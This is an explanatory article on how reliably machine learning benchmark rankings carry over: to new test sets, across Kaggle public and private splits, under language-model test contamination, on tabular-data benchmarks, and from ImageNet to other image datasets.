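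*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the loss to noise in the matching. The paper explains this with two piles of coins, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. If you flip every coin ten times and keep only the fair coins that land heads each time, their records will match those of the rigged coins. On the next ten flips, though, the fair coins will land heads about half the time.

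Selection frequencies based on about ten workers have the same problem. The Flickr pool contained many doubtful photographs, while the original ImageNet had already been filtered. A high measured frequency was therefore more likely to be due to luck for a new photograph than for an old one. When Engstrom and colleagues showed both sets to 40 workers per photograph, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new one. When they redid the matching using the original measurements from only five workers per photograph, the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise contributed to it.

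After correcting for the bias, they estimate the unexplained drop at 3.6 ± 1.5 points instead of 11.7. Their estimate of the slope falls from 1.13 to 1.01 ± 0.09, so it is no longer clearly above one. This weakens the evidence against overfitting, but a slope of one still means that gains on the old test set were real. The two teams disagree about how far scores transfer to fresh photographs, but neither found the steady loss of progress that would indicate heavy adaptive overfitting.

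### A hundred and twenty competitions

Two image benchmarks provide limited evidence, and a rebuilt test set always differs somewhat from the original. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, avoids the second problem by normally splitting each test set at random into a public and a private part. The public part determines the leaderboard during the competition, and the private part determines the winner at the end. Participants tune against the public part but get no feedback from the private one.

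Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In the 34 that used plain accuracy, the average gap between the two scores was usually within 2 points and was negative about as often as positive. Five competitions had larger gaps. One of these had a faulty split, three had a public or private test set of about 200 items or fewer, and one took all its test data from seven people. Among the top tenth of submissions in the four busiest competitions, where overfitting would do the most harm, the two scores differed by about 1 point at most.

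The overfitting was small but probably not zero. Large gaps were more common than a simple model of random splits predicts, especially among the top submissions. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting.

The study leaves out changes of rank because teams with nearly equal scores can change places by luck alone. Its finding is therefore strong evidence about scores, but it supports the transfer of rankings only for submissions whose scores differ by more than the noise.

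### Why test sets last so long

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation for this durability. Two models that are each right on three quarters of the items, and whose errors are independent, would be both right or both wrong on 62.5% of them. Among 66 ImageNet models, pairs agreed in this way on 85% of images on average, compared with 62% if their errors were independent. Because similar models tend to get the same images right and wrong, testing a second one adds little chance of a misleading score.

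With ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the usual bound allows researchers to test about 257,000 models, fixed in advance, while keeping the chance that any score is off by more than a percentage point to 5%. Accounting for the models' similarity raises that number about fourfold. When researchers choose models in response to earlier scores, the proof also requires that a fairly small set of models can stand in for everything they might submit. Mania and colleagues see similarity as one cause among several, alongside the implicit Ladder and the large number of categories, which makes luck harder to exploit. This explanation also implies that a field that suddenly tried very different methods would use up its test sets faster.

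### Language models and leaked tests

In all these studies, researchers trained models on known data that did not include the test answers. Adaptive overfitting could occur only through published scores, which reveal little about the test. Language models learn from vast collections of web text, which can include the test answers themselves. This contamination can happen even if developers act in good faith, as *Measuring what Matters* (2025) points out. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives it as one reason for dropping a popular coding benchmark.

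The closest counterpart to the ImageNet experiment is GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new school arithmetic problems that mirror the older benchmark GSM8K. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write the problems without help from language models and matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to those in GSM8K. They checked more carefully than usual that the new problems were no harder. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved on average 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones. Two language models that predate GSM8K each scored about the same on both sets.

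Some models nevertheless lost up to 8 points on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families scored lower at almost every size, while the scores of the strongest models of the time, from several companies, barely changed. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K also tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had memorised test items. This pattern is worse for rankings than the ImageNet one, because when only some developers' models drop, they can fall below rivals they had beaten. Even the models with large drops could solve many new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but got more than half of them right.

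School arithmetic is no longer a very informative test of models. *VeRA* (2026) describes a way to generate fresh versions of existing problems automatically. New versions of GSM8K problems lowered the score of only one of 16 models. Fresh versions of other problems did show that rankings were distorted, so stable scores on an easy benchmark are weak evidence that results will hold on harder ones.

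Scores fell further in coding tests from November 2026. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compares two models on 89 programming tasks and on versions of them with changed requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%. Kimi stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 8 points to 5.5. The changed tasks may be harder, and the comparison has no equivalent of Zhang and colleagues' human checks. The drops alone therefore don't prove that the models had memorised anything or that their developers had trained them for this kind of test.

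The same paper has more direct evidence for base models, which are language models that have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave four of them a few solved examples and a test question, and let them keep writing after the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the test set that were not in the prompt, in order and with their answers. Over many runs, it reproduced 96% of the problems in the coding benchmark HumanEval with their official solutions, including a spelling mistake in one case. The researchers then recalculated the average over 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked item as wrong.

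| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked items counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

After the correction, ERNIE drops from first place to last, and Kendall's tau between the original and corrected rankings is −0.67. ERNIE's corrected score of 68.6 is a low estimate, because the model might well have solved some of the leaked items without having seen them, and it might not come last on fresh questions. But its original lead was only 5 points, and 16.6 points of its average came from items it could recite.

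## Why can the best method on one task be worse on another?

Methods usually keep their ranking on new test items for the same task, unless the original test has leaked into some method's training data. The ranking is less likely to hold on a different task, because a method's lead can be real but depend on a feature of the old task that the new one lacks. The no-free-lunch theorem even seems to imply that, averaged over all possible tasks, no method is better than any other.

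### The no free lunch theorem

David Wolpert proved the "no free lunch" theorem in the 1990s. If all possible ways of labelling a set of inputs have equal weight, every learning algorithm has the same average accuracy on inputs outside its training data. With two possible labels, that accuracy is 50%.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty or not. Two learners, Steady and Contrary, have tried the same six kinds and found none of them tasty. Each of the remaining two kinds could be tasty or not, so there are four possibilities. Steady expects the last two kinds to be like the first six, while Contrary expects both to be tasty.

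| Truth about the two untried kinds | Steady gets right | Contrary gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Neither is tasty | 2 | 0 |
| Only the first is tasty | 1 | 1 |
| Only the second is tasty | 1 | 1 |
| Both are tasty | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Any other rule would also average one right answer out of two. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves the general case by counting. With k labels and n inputs, m of them already seen, kⁿ⁻ᵐ labellings fit the training data. For any unseen input, each label appears in exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of these labellings, so it is correct in 1/k of the cases, whatever the training data.

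Researchers often choose between methods by cross-validation, which means setting aside parts of the training data in turn and testing the methods on them. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, points out that, averaged over all possible targets, choosing the method that did worst in these tests works as well as choosing the one that did best. By the same reasoning, the method ranked last on a benchmark would do as well as the one ranked first when averaged over all possible targets.

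### What the average leaves out

Giving all labellings equal weight is the same as labelling every unseen bowl by tossing a coin. Nobody expects a method to predict coin tosses, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that the equal weights assume that learning is impossible.

The labels in real datasets are far from random. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* by using trained neural networks to compress the labels of real tables and images. Among all strings of a given length, at most about two in a million can be shortened by 20 bits or more, but most of the labels they tested shrank by far more than would be likely by chance. The theorem's average therefore consists almost entirely of problems unlike those found in practice.

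Once the weights are unequal, the learners are no longer equal either. Let P(f) be the weight of a possible truth f. A learner's expected accuracy is

Σ P(f) × (its accuracy if f is true)

If "neither is tasty" has a weight of 0.7 and the other three possibilities have 0.1 each, Steady has an expected accuracy of 80% and Contrary 20%. Wolpert also reads the theorem's equal weights as a mathematical tool rather than a claim about the world, and says an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the problems it is applied to.

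Wolpert warns that unequal weights on real problems don't by themselves favor Steady, because moving the 0.7 to "both are tasty" would make Contrary the better learner. Preferring Steady requires a belief about which problems are likely. Ebtekar and colleagues show that past experience can't supply this belief by logic alone, by applying the theorem a second time with whole problems in place of single inputs. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever assumes equal weights. They keep a weaker claim that needs no weights: every algorithm that works from data alone does badly on some problem where another algorithm does well.

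So every method can lose its lead on some task, but the mathematics doesn't establish how often this happens on real problems. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of advertising clicks and flight delays into image form and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still learned to predict, presumably because a general preference for simple patterns helps with both kinds of data. This is a good argument against the common claim that every task needs its own specially designed method, but it doesn't show that one method will be the best on all tasks.

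### Built-in assumptions: the case of tables

Many rules fit any given set of training data, so a method must prefer some to others. This preference is its inductive bias. Steady's bias is easy to state, while a real method's bias usually comes from its design. The best-studied example of how inductive bias affects rankings is tables of data, such as patient records with columns for age and weight.

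A decision tree splits the rows of a table using one column at a time, for example by whether age is over 60, and makes a single prediction for each resulting group. Random forests and boosted trees combine many such trees. A plain neural network first computes weighted sums of all the columns, and its predictions tend to change smoothly as the inputs change.

Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, compared tree-based models with neural networks on 45 datasets with at most 10,000 training rows. They tried about 400 settings per method and dataset, and the trees performed better at every tuning budget. To find out why, they smoothed the target values in the training data. This greatly reduced the trees' accuracy but hardly affected the networks', so the trees had evidently been fitting abrupt changes that the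 networks missed. They also added columns of random noise, which hurt plain networks more than trees.

The most informative experiment rotated the data randomly, replacing the columns with mixtures of columns, such as 0.8 × age + 0.6 × weight, with both on a common scale. This loses no information, because anyone who knows the rotation can undo it. But a split on a single column no longer separates rows by one meaningful quantity, such as age, and the neural networks now beat the trees. The ranking reversed because the rotation changed how well the data fit the methods' assumptions, while the rows and labels stayed the same.

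The 2022 result is out of date as a comparison of trees and neural networks. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) ran 16 methods on 51 datasets selected from 1,053. With ordinary tuning, a boosted-tree program called CatBoost came first. When they combined many differently tuned versions of each method, two neural networks, TabM and RealMLP, and another boosted-tree program, LightGBM, overtook CatBoost.

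On small datasets, a new kind of method, the tabular foundation model, was already ahead. This is a neural network trained in advance on a huge number of tables, often artificial ones. The user supplies labelled rows together with the rows to predict, and the model predicts their labels without further training. Much of its inductive bias comes from the tables its developers chose.

*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports TabArena's leaderboard as of October 2026, along with that of BeyondArena, a newer and more varied benchmark. Both use Elo scores, as Chatbot Arena does, but calculate them from methods' results on datasets instead of from votes. Cheng and colleagues, whose own model is TabAbax, selected the eight methods below.

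| Method | Kind | TabArena rank (of 99) | TabArena Elo | BeyondArena rank (of 41) | BeyondArena Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabFM | Foundation model | 6 | 1781 | 8 | 1274 |
| Causilo | Foundation model | 7 | 1780 | 5 | 1329 |
| TabAbax | Foundation model | 11 | 1676 | 10 | 1238 |
| TabPFN-2.6 | Foundation model | 14 | 1577 | 13 | 1176 |
| TabICLv2 | Foundation model | 16 | 1561 | 16 | 1170 |
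| TabDPT-1.3 | Foundation model | 18 | 1517 | 22 | 1123 |
| LightGBM, tuned | Boosted trees | 25 | 1411 | 19 | 1150 |
| XGBoost, tuned | Boosted trees | 36 | 1359 | 25 | 1113 |

Of the 28 pairs among these eight methods, 26 rank in the same order on both benchmarks, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.86. One of the two reversals involves TabFM and Causilo, which were nearly tied on TabArena. The size of the leads carries over less well than the order. By the Elo formula, Causilo should beat tuned LightGBM on 89% of TabArena's datasets but on only 74% of BeyondArena's.

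Cheng and colleagues also show how specific an inductive bias can be. They kept the architecture of an older model, TabICLv2, and improved only the artificial tables used to train it. When the task was to predict a number, such as a price, this raised the model's TabArena score by 228 points, enough to beat the old version on about 79% of datasets. When the task was to predict a category, the score rose by 12 points, enough to beat the old version on about 52% of datasets, so a developer who tested only on categories would have seen little benefit from the change.

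Most earlier benchmarks left out the kinds of data on which foundation models struggle, so the BeyondArena team built one that includes them. They chose 142 datasets out of 1,128, some with up to a million training rows. In some datasets, the test rows are later than the training rows. In others, called grouped datasets, the test rows come from people or places absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. *Beyond IID* (2026), which presents the benchmark, reports that foundation models did well on datasets with up to 100,000 rows, but tuned trees and ordinary networks were ahead on larger or grouped ones. Several members of the team develop foundation models, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate these weaknesses.

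Results on individual datasets matter more to someone who has only one dataset. At least one foundation model matched or beat all the older methods on 70% of the datasets, but TabICLv2, the most frequent clear winner, came first on only 19%. A newer model has since narrowed the gaps. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that this model ranks first on BeyondArena overall, but that tuned neural networks still lead on the grouped, temporal and large datasets.

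Text in a table's columns also changes how methods rank. *STRABLE* (2026) tests 445 combinations of a text encoder, which turns words into numbers, and a prediction method on 108 tables. Foundation models such as TabPFN-2.5 did best overall, and a simple encoder that counts short character sequences was usually enough for them. However, the tau between the rankings on the third of tables with the fewest words per cell and the third with the most was only about 0.09, so which of two combinations did better on short entries predicted which did better on long ones barely better than chance. Most tables contain short entries like names and codes, which give a large language model little meaning to use. On the five tables made up mainly of free text, encoders based on large language models moved into the top ten.

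### The amount of data

Two methods can also change places on the same task, with the same kind of data, if the number of training examples changes. Suppose their error rates depend on the number of examples n as follows:

- Method A: 0.05 + 2/√n
- Method B: 0.10 + 0.5/√n

The first term is the error that remains however much data there is. The second term is the extra error from learning from a limited sample. Method A is more flexible, so it can eventually reach a lower error, but it needs many examples to do so.

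| Training examples | Error of A | Error of B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.15 | B |
| 400 | 0.15 | 0.125 | B |
| 900 | 0.117 | 0.117 | Tie |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.105 | A |

The curves cross where 2/√n − 0.5/√n = 0.10 − 0.05, so √n = 30 and n = 900 training examples. A benchmark with 10,000 training examples would correctly rank A first by 3.5 points, and more fresh test data would not remove that margin, but an ecologist with only 400 labelled moths for training would still do better with B.

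BeyondArena offers some evidence on the effect of dataset size. On the 22 datasets with more than 100,000 training rows, TabICLv2 and another foundation model, TabPFN-3, fell far behind. TabICLv2's developers had trained it on artificial tables of at most 60,000 rows, which may be part of the reason. But this comparison doesn't isolate size as a learning curve on a single growing dataset would, because large datasets may also differ from small ones in other ways. For example, 57% of the temporal datasets had more than 100,000 rows, compared with 8% of the rest. The BeyondArena team therefore fitted a statistical model to predict the best foundation model's rank on each dataset from size, type of task and several other properties. Only having more than 100,000 rows and being grouped made a significant difference, so the apparent weakness on temporal data was mostly due to dataset size.

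Learning curves don't have to cross. Goldblum and colleagues argue that a flexible method with a built-in penalty for complicated solutions can do well with both little and plenty of data. Cross-validation can also choose between A and B at each dataset size, and they find that choosing this way loses little accuracy, even with many candidates. Readers can't make this choice from a leaderboard, because it reports results only for the amount of data in the benchmark.

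### Cues that hold only in the benchmark

The chest X-ray classifiers that detected drains instead of collapsed lungs had learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the benchmark but not where people want to use the model. Shortcuts can change the ranking of methods as well as lower their scores. In a hypothetical benchmark of two moth species, one usually sits on a white sheet and the other on bark, so a model that relies on the background alone classifies 95% of the photographs correctly. It ranks above a model that relies on wing patterns, which scores 93%. At a new site where both species sit on either surface equally often, the background model drops to 50% and the wing model stays at 93%.

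Language tests have had the same problem. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* cites experiments in which researchers shuffled the words of reading-comprehension questions until the questions made no sense. Models tuned for the benchmark still gave the expected answers, so getting those answers can't have required understanding the questions.

A careless division into training and test data can create shortcuts too. If a table has several rows per patient and the benchmark's designers divide the rows at random, most patients end up on both sides. A model can then do well by recognising patients, which doesn't help with new ones. *Beyond IID* compares random splits with proper grouped splits on two datasets. The rankings from the two kinds of split had a tau of 0.49 on one dataset and 0.60 on the other, so the random split reversed about a quarter of the pairs of methods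 on the first and a fifth on the second.

The right way to split data into training and test sets depends on how the model will be used. An investigator looking for fraud among past card payments can reasonably test a model on a random sample of them. A bank that wants to block new payments must test on payments made after those in the training data, or it will favour models that use information from the future. The investigator and the bank could therefore start with the same data and correctly choose different models.

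Models with the same benchmark score can still perform differently elsewhere. Suppose the background and the wing pattern each give the right answer for 95% of the moths. The two models then tie, and a buyer can't tell from the score which one will fail at the new site. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained the same image classifier repeatedly, changing only the random starting point. The copies were almost equally accurate on the ordinary test images but differed far more on corrupted ones, such as pixelated photographs. Classifiers of eye disease likewise performed similarly on the standard test but differed on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data.

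Underspecification is a problem for anyone who uses a leaderboard to choose a method. The top entry gives the score of one trained model, or the average of a few. Retraining the method produces another model, which will probably match the published score on the benchmark but may rely on different cues. More test items of the same kind wouldn't reveal this difference, because the models differ only on kinds of items that the benchmark doesn't contain.

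### Can a finite benchmark stand for general ability?

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and four co-authors argue that no benchmark, however large, can measure general ability. The title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world and finds that a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

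Their argument starts from the fact that a benchmark is a finite collection of items that somebody chose. The choices often reflect convenience. GLUE's creators found its English language tasks through an informal survey of colleagues. Choices also reflect a point of view, and ImageNet would look very different if its makers had searched the web in Hindi. Adding more items doesn't turn the collection into a sample of all tasks, because nobody has a full list to sample from. A top score therefore supports a claim about the tasks in the collection, which is much narrower than a claim about "general language understanding."

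This seems right, and the no free lunch theorem supports it, since a benchmark in effect gives some problems a positive weight and all others none. But ranking methods requires much less than measuring general ability. If method A is better than method B for reasons that also apply to other tasks, a narrow benchmark can reveal it. MNIST contains only digits, but a method that does badly on it is unlikely to do well on photographs. Raji et al. themselves accept that large benchmarks are quite good indicators of performance on other benchmarks, which they attribute to overlap in content. Studies of image datasets have tested this directly.

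*STRABLE* measured how stable method rankings are for tables with text. It repeatedly drew two separate sets of 54 tables and ranked all the methods on each. The two rankings had an average tau of about 0.86, so they put 93% of pairs of methods in the same order. Both rankings contain sampling noise, so each should be closer to the true average order than to the other. Extrapolating to all 108 tables, *STRABLE* estimates a tau of 0.93 between the benchmark's ranking and the one that an unlimited supply of similar tables would give.

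That estimate applies only to similar tables, because it treats the 108 tables as a random sample from a larger population. It also concerns the average over that population, which can hide large differences within it. When the team ranked the methods separately for eight fields of application, the rankings for most fields agreed with the overall ranking about as well as a ranking from a random set of the same number of tables. Food was the clear exception, with a tau of 0.27 on six tables, several of them full of wordy product reviews. Although the overall ranking is a reliable guide to the average table with text, it is a poor one for somebody who wants to analyse restaurant reviews.

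## Do rankings of image classifiers carry over to other datasets?

Image classification is the best-studied case of ranking transfer. Several teams have tested networks with known ImageNet accuracies on other image datasets, with conflicting results. The correlation between performance on ImageNet and performance elsewhere was 0.99 in one experiment and −0.44 in another. Differences in datasets, networks and training procedures explain much of the disagreement, but not all of it.

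### Sixteen networks on twelve datasets

Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared 16 networks on 12 datasets of food, birds, cars, textures and other subjects. The networks' ImageNet accuracies ran from 71.6% to 80.8%. The team used each network in three ways:

- **Fixed features.** They trained the network on ImageNet, froze it, and trained only a simple classifier on the numbers that its second-to-last layer produced for each new picture.
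- **Fine-tuning.** They started from the ImageNet-trained network and trained all of it further on the new dataset.
- **From scratch.** They kept the architecture but started from random numbers, so the network learned nothing from ImageNet.

The table gives the correlation r between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the new datasets. If scores follow a normal distribution, Kendall's tau is (2/π) × arcsin(r), and we can use it to estimate the share of pairs of networks that keep their order on the new datasets.

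| Use of the network | r | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed features | 0.99 | 95% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.96 | 91% |
| From scratch, all 12 datasets | 0.55 | 69% |
| From scratch, the 5 larger datasets | 0.86 | 83% |
| From scratch, the 7 datasets with under 10,000 training pictures | 0.29 | 59% |

Someone with a single dataset should expect less agreement than this, because Kornblith and colleagues averaged each network's results over the datasets before calculating r. Averaging cancels out much of the variation specific to each dataset. If that variation were independent across datasets and equally large in each, a correlation of 0.96 with the average of twelve datasets would correspond to about 0.70 with any one of them, which would put 75% of pairs of networks in the same order.

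The 0.99 correlation also depends on how the networks were trained on ImageNet. Kornblith and colleagues trained all of them with the same settings. When they used the developers' publicly released versions instead, the correlation for fixed features was low and not statistically significant. Some developers had used techniques such as label smoothing, which trains a network to assign less than full probability to the correct answer. These choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point, but they changed accuracy on the new datasets by about as much as the gap between the best and worst networks. Their effect was much smaller after fine-tuning.

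### A dataset built to be unlike ImageNet

All twelve datasets contain photographs from the web, as ImageNet does, so the agreement might only show that the datasets are alike. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, built a dataset of ImageNet's size that differed from it as much as possible in other ways:

1. They listed the nouns in the captions of LAION-5B, a public collection of more than five billion captioned pictures from the web.
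2. They removed nouns that name ImageNet categories and nouns with too few pictures.
3. They kept only the most specific of the remaining nouns and filtered out unsafe ones.
4. They used a language model trained only on text to compare captions with the nouns' dictionary definitions, and chose 1,000 nouns with close matches and 1,000 pictures for each.

Nobody checked the labels by hand, so many are wrong. The dataset's categories include "cleats" and "batter", whereas ImageNet has many dog breeds. A network trained to tell which of the two datasets a picture came from was right 97% of the time.

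Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known architectures from scratch on ImageNot. From best to worst, they ranked EfficientNet V2, ConvNeXt, Vision Transformer, ResNet, Inception V3, DenseNet, MobileNet V3, VGG and AlexNet. To avoid unconsciously tuning until the expected order appeared, they fixed the tuning rules in advance and gave every architecture the same budget.

The nine architectures ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. The probability of matching a given order by chance is 1 in 362,880. Accuracy was much lower on ImageNot, at about 40% for AlexNet and 60% for EfficientNet, compared with 57% and 85% on ImageNet. But the best network was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets, and the other networks' relative gains also matched closely (r = 0.99).

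Hardt concludes in the essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that the main scientific product of benchmarks is a ranking of models, because accuracy figures don't carry over even between similar datasets. By this argument, researchers would have picked the same best models if they had spent the 2010s competing on ImageNot. A benchmark with noisy labels and odd categories could then still produce a useful ranking, provided it was large and varied. Hardt doesn't extend this claim to today's language models, whose developers train on different data and whose benchmarks combine many tasks.

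ImageNot is strong evidence that the main advances of the ImageNet period were not specific to ImageNet. It is weaker evidence about the ranking of architectures with similar accuracy, because Salaudeen and Hardt chose architectures that marked notable changes in design over a decade. When they trained the same architectures three times each on CIFAR-10, the order held on average, but the error bars of most of the best ones overlapped. ImageNot also resembles ImageNet in that it has a million pictures from the web.

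### Six practical datasets

Kornblith later reached a less favourable result with Fang and Schmidt in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023). They chose six datasets collected for a practical purpose rather than gathered from the web. They fine-tuned 19 architectures, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, and tuned the settings of each one extensively.

Across all 19 networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy generally did better on the practical tasks. The trend was much weaker among networks with at least 70% ImageNet accuracy. The slope in the table is the number of points gained on the practical task for each extra point of ImageNet accuracy, with every metric on a scale from 0 to 100.

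| Task | Training pictures | Correlation above 70% | Slope above 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating proteins in microscope images | 22,582 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Identifying animals in camera-trap pictures | 14,071 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Detecting melanoma, a skin cancer | 46,372 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Diagnosing disease in cassava leaves | 17,118 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Grading eye disease that can cause blindness | 2,930 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
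| Classifying land use in satellite images | 21,600 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Correlation measures how consistently better ImageNet scores go with better scores on another task, while slope measures how large the gain is. The protein task has the steepest slope but only a modest correlation, so networks that are better on ImageNet gain the most there on average, though not reliably. The melanoma task has the highest correlation, but ten extra points on ImageNet correspond to only half a point there.

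The choice of metric also affects how closely melanoma results follow the ImageNet ranking. The competition scored entries by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a random diseased case a higher score than a random healthy one. When Fang and colleagues used accuracy instead, the results followed the ImageNet ranking more closely.

### What a narrow range does to a correlation

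Leaving out the weaker networks lowers a correlation even if nothing else changes. Suppose a network's score on the new task is

a + b × (ImageNet accuracy) + e

where b is the slope and e is a deviation with standard deviation σ. If s is the standard deviation of the networks' ImageNet accuracies, the correlation is

r = b × s / √(b²s² + σ²)

With a slope of 0.5 and deviations of 2 points, r is 0.89 if the ImageNet accuracies have a standard deviation of 8 points, but 0.45 if their standard deviation is only 2 points. This effect, called restriction of range, occurs because the networks differ less in ImageNet accuracy while the deviations stay the same size, so the deviations determine which network scores higher in more of the comparisons.

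The slope is 0.5 in both cases, since each extra point on ImageNet still goes with an extra half point on the new task. Restriction of range can therefore explain a low correlation, but not a slope near zero. If the slope falls when the weaker networks are left out, the relation probably flattens among the stronger ones.

A narrow range does make the slope harder to estimate. With n networks, its standard error is

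(b / r) × √((1 − r²) / (n − 2))

Even if all 19 networks had counted, the standard error for the protein task would be about 0.26, nearly as large as the slope itself. The apparent gains on proteins and camera traps could therefore be due to chance. The evidence for a nearly flat line is stronger on the eye and cassava tasks, where the standard error is only about 0.04, so the true slopes are unlikely to be much above 0.1.

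### Was there any room for improvement?

A flat line could also mean that the task is too easy to separate the networks. Classifying satellite images is nearly that easy, because every network that scored above 60% on ImageNet classified more than 98.5% of the images correctly.

In the eye disease task, by contrast, ten extra points of ImageNet accuracy would bring only 0.1 points on the table's scale, going by the fitted slope. The task's metric, weighted kappa, measures agreement with clinicians' grades, and 1 is perfect agreement. Fang and colleagues found that stronger data augmentation (colour changes and geometric distortions of the training pictures) could by itself raise kappa by 0.03, or 3 points on the table's scale.

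Fang and colleagues then used larger images and more training data, and entered three networks in the competition that had supplied the dataset. ResNet-50 and Inception-ResNet v2 both scored 0.896, while the deeper ResNet-152 scored 0.890. The competition's winners scored 0.927 with a single Inception-ResNet v2 and 0.936 with a combination of networks. The winners had used 88,702 extra pictures from an earlier competition, about thirty times as many as in Fang and colleagues' original training set. Since the same architecture scored 0.896 in one entry and 0.927 in the other, the lower score could still be improved, and the remaining gains came from data and training procedure.

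### Five hundred random architectures

Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021) found the most extreme reversals, in *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*. They randomly generated 500 architectures of one general type, which all needed about the same amount of computation but differed in depth, width and other details. They trained each one from scratch on ImageNet and eight other datasets, then calculated Spearman's rho between the rankings.

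They also made smaller versions of ImageNet by keeping only 100, 10, 5 or 2 randomly chosen categories. The last column compares each dataset with the version closest to it in number of categories.

| Dataset | Categories | Rho with ImageNet | Rho with the closest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beetle species | 291 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Coral reefs | 9 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
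| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Cracks in concrete | 2 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | −0.10 | 0.45 |
| Natural scenes | 6 | −0.38 | 0.19 |
| Power lines | 2 | −0.44 | 0.29 |

If scores follow a normal distribution, the architecture that did better on ImageNet would also do better on power lines in only about 35% of pairs. Depth was one reason, since the best architectures on ImageNet had at least ten blocks of layers, while the best ones for power lines and natural scenes had fewer than ten. The deeper networks also made more errors on their training pictures, so they were not simply memorising those pictures.

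Rankings also differed because the datasets had different numbers of categories. Reducing ImageNet's categories to match each dataset raised the average rho from 0.19 to 0.51. Versions of ImageNet with fewer categories also contain fewer pictures, so Tuggener and colleagues made a version with all 1,000 categories but only ten pictures of each. For three of the datasets that had disagreed most with ImageNet, its rankings agreed slightly better than those from full ImageNet, but much less well than those from a ten-category version. Most of the improvement therefore came from changing the number of categories, not the amount of data.

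The short, simple training is open to objection because the networks got 18% to 40% of CIFAR-10 images wrong, although similar networks can get error rates below 6%. Training them for more than six times as long brought the best error rate below 10% but barely changed the relation between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results.

A more important limitation is that nobody chooses among random architectures that use the same amount of compute. Leading architectures often ranked higher because they were larger, an advantage this experiment excludes. Salaudeen and Hardt also trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, and their nine landmark architectures kept their ImageNet order to within the error bars. So whether an ImageNet ranking holds on CIFAR-10 depends on which architectures it includes.

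### Medical images

*Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) compared two standard ImageNet networks with CBR, a family of simple networks with only four or five layers. The main task was to detect eye disease in about 200,000 retinal photographs. The paper also repeated part of the experiment with only 5,000 training pictures. The retinal results are AUCs in percent, and "pretrained" means that the network was first trained on ImageNet.

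| Network | ImageNet top-5 accuracy | Retina, from scratch | Retina, pretrained | 5,000 pictures, from scratch | 5,000 pictures, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 93.9 | 96.6 | 96.7 | – | – |
| ResNet-50 | 92.0 | 96.4 | 96.7 | 92.2 | 94.6 |
| CBR-LargeT | 77.5 | 96.2 | 96.2 | 93.6 | 93.9 |
| CBR-LargeW | 75.1 | 95.8 | 95.8 | 93.6 | 93.7 |
| CBR-Tiny | 73.5 | 95.8 | 95.8 | – | – |
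| CBR-Small | 67.6 | 95.7 | 95.8 | – | – |

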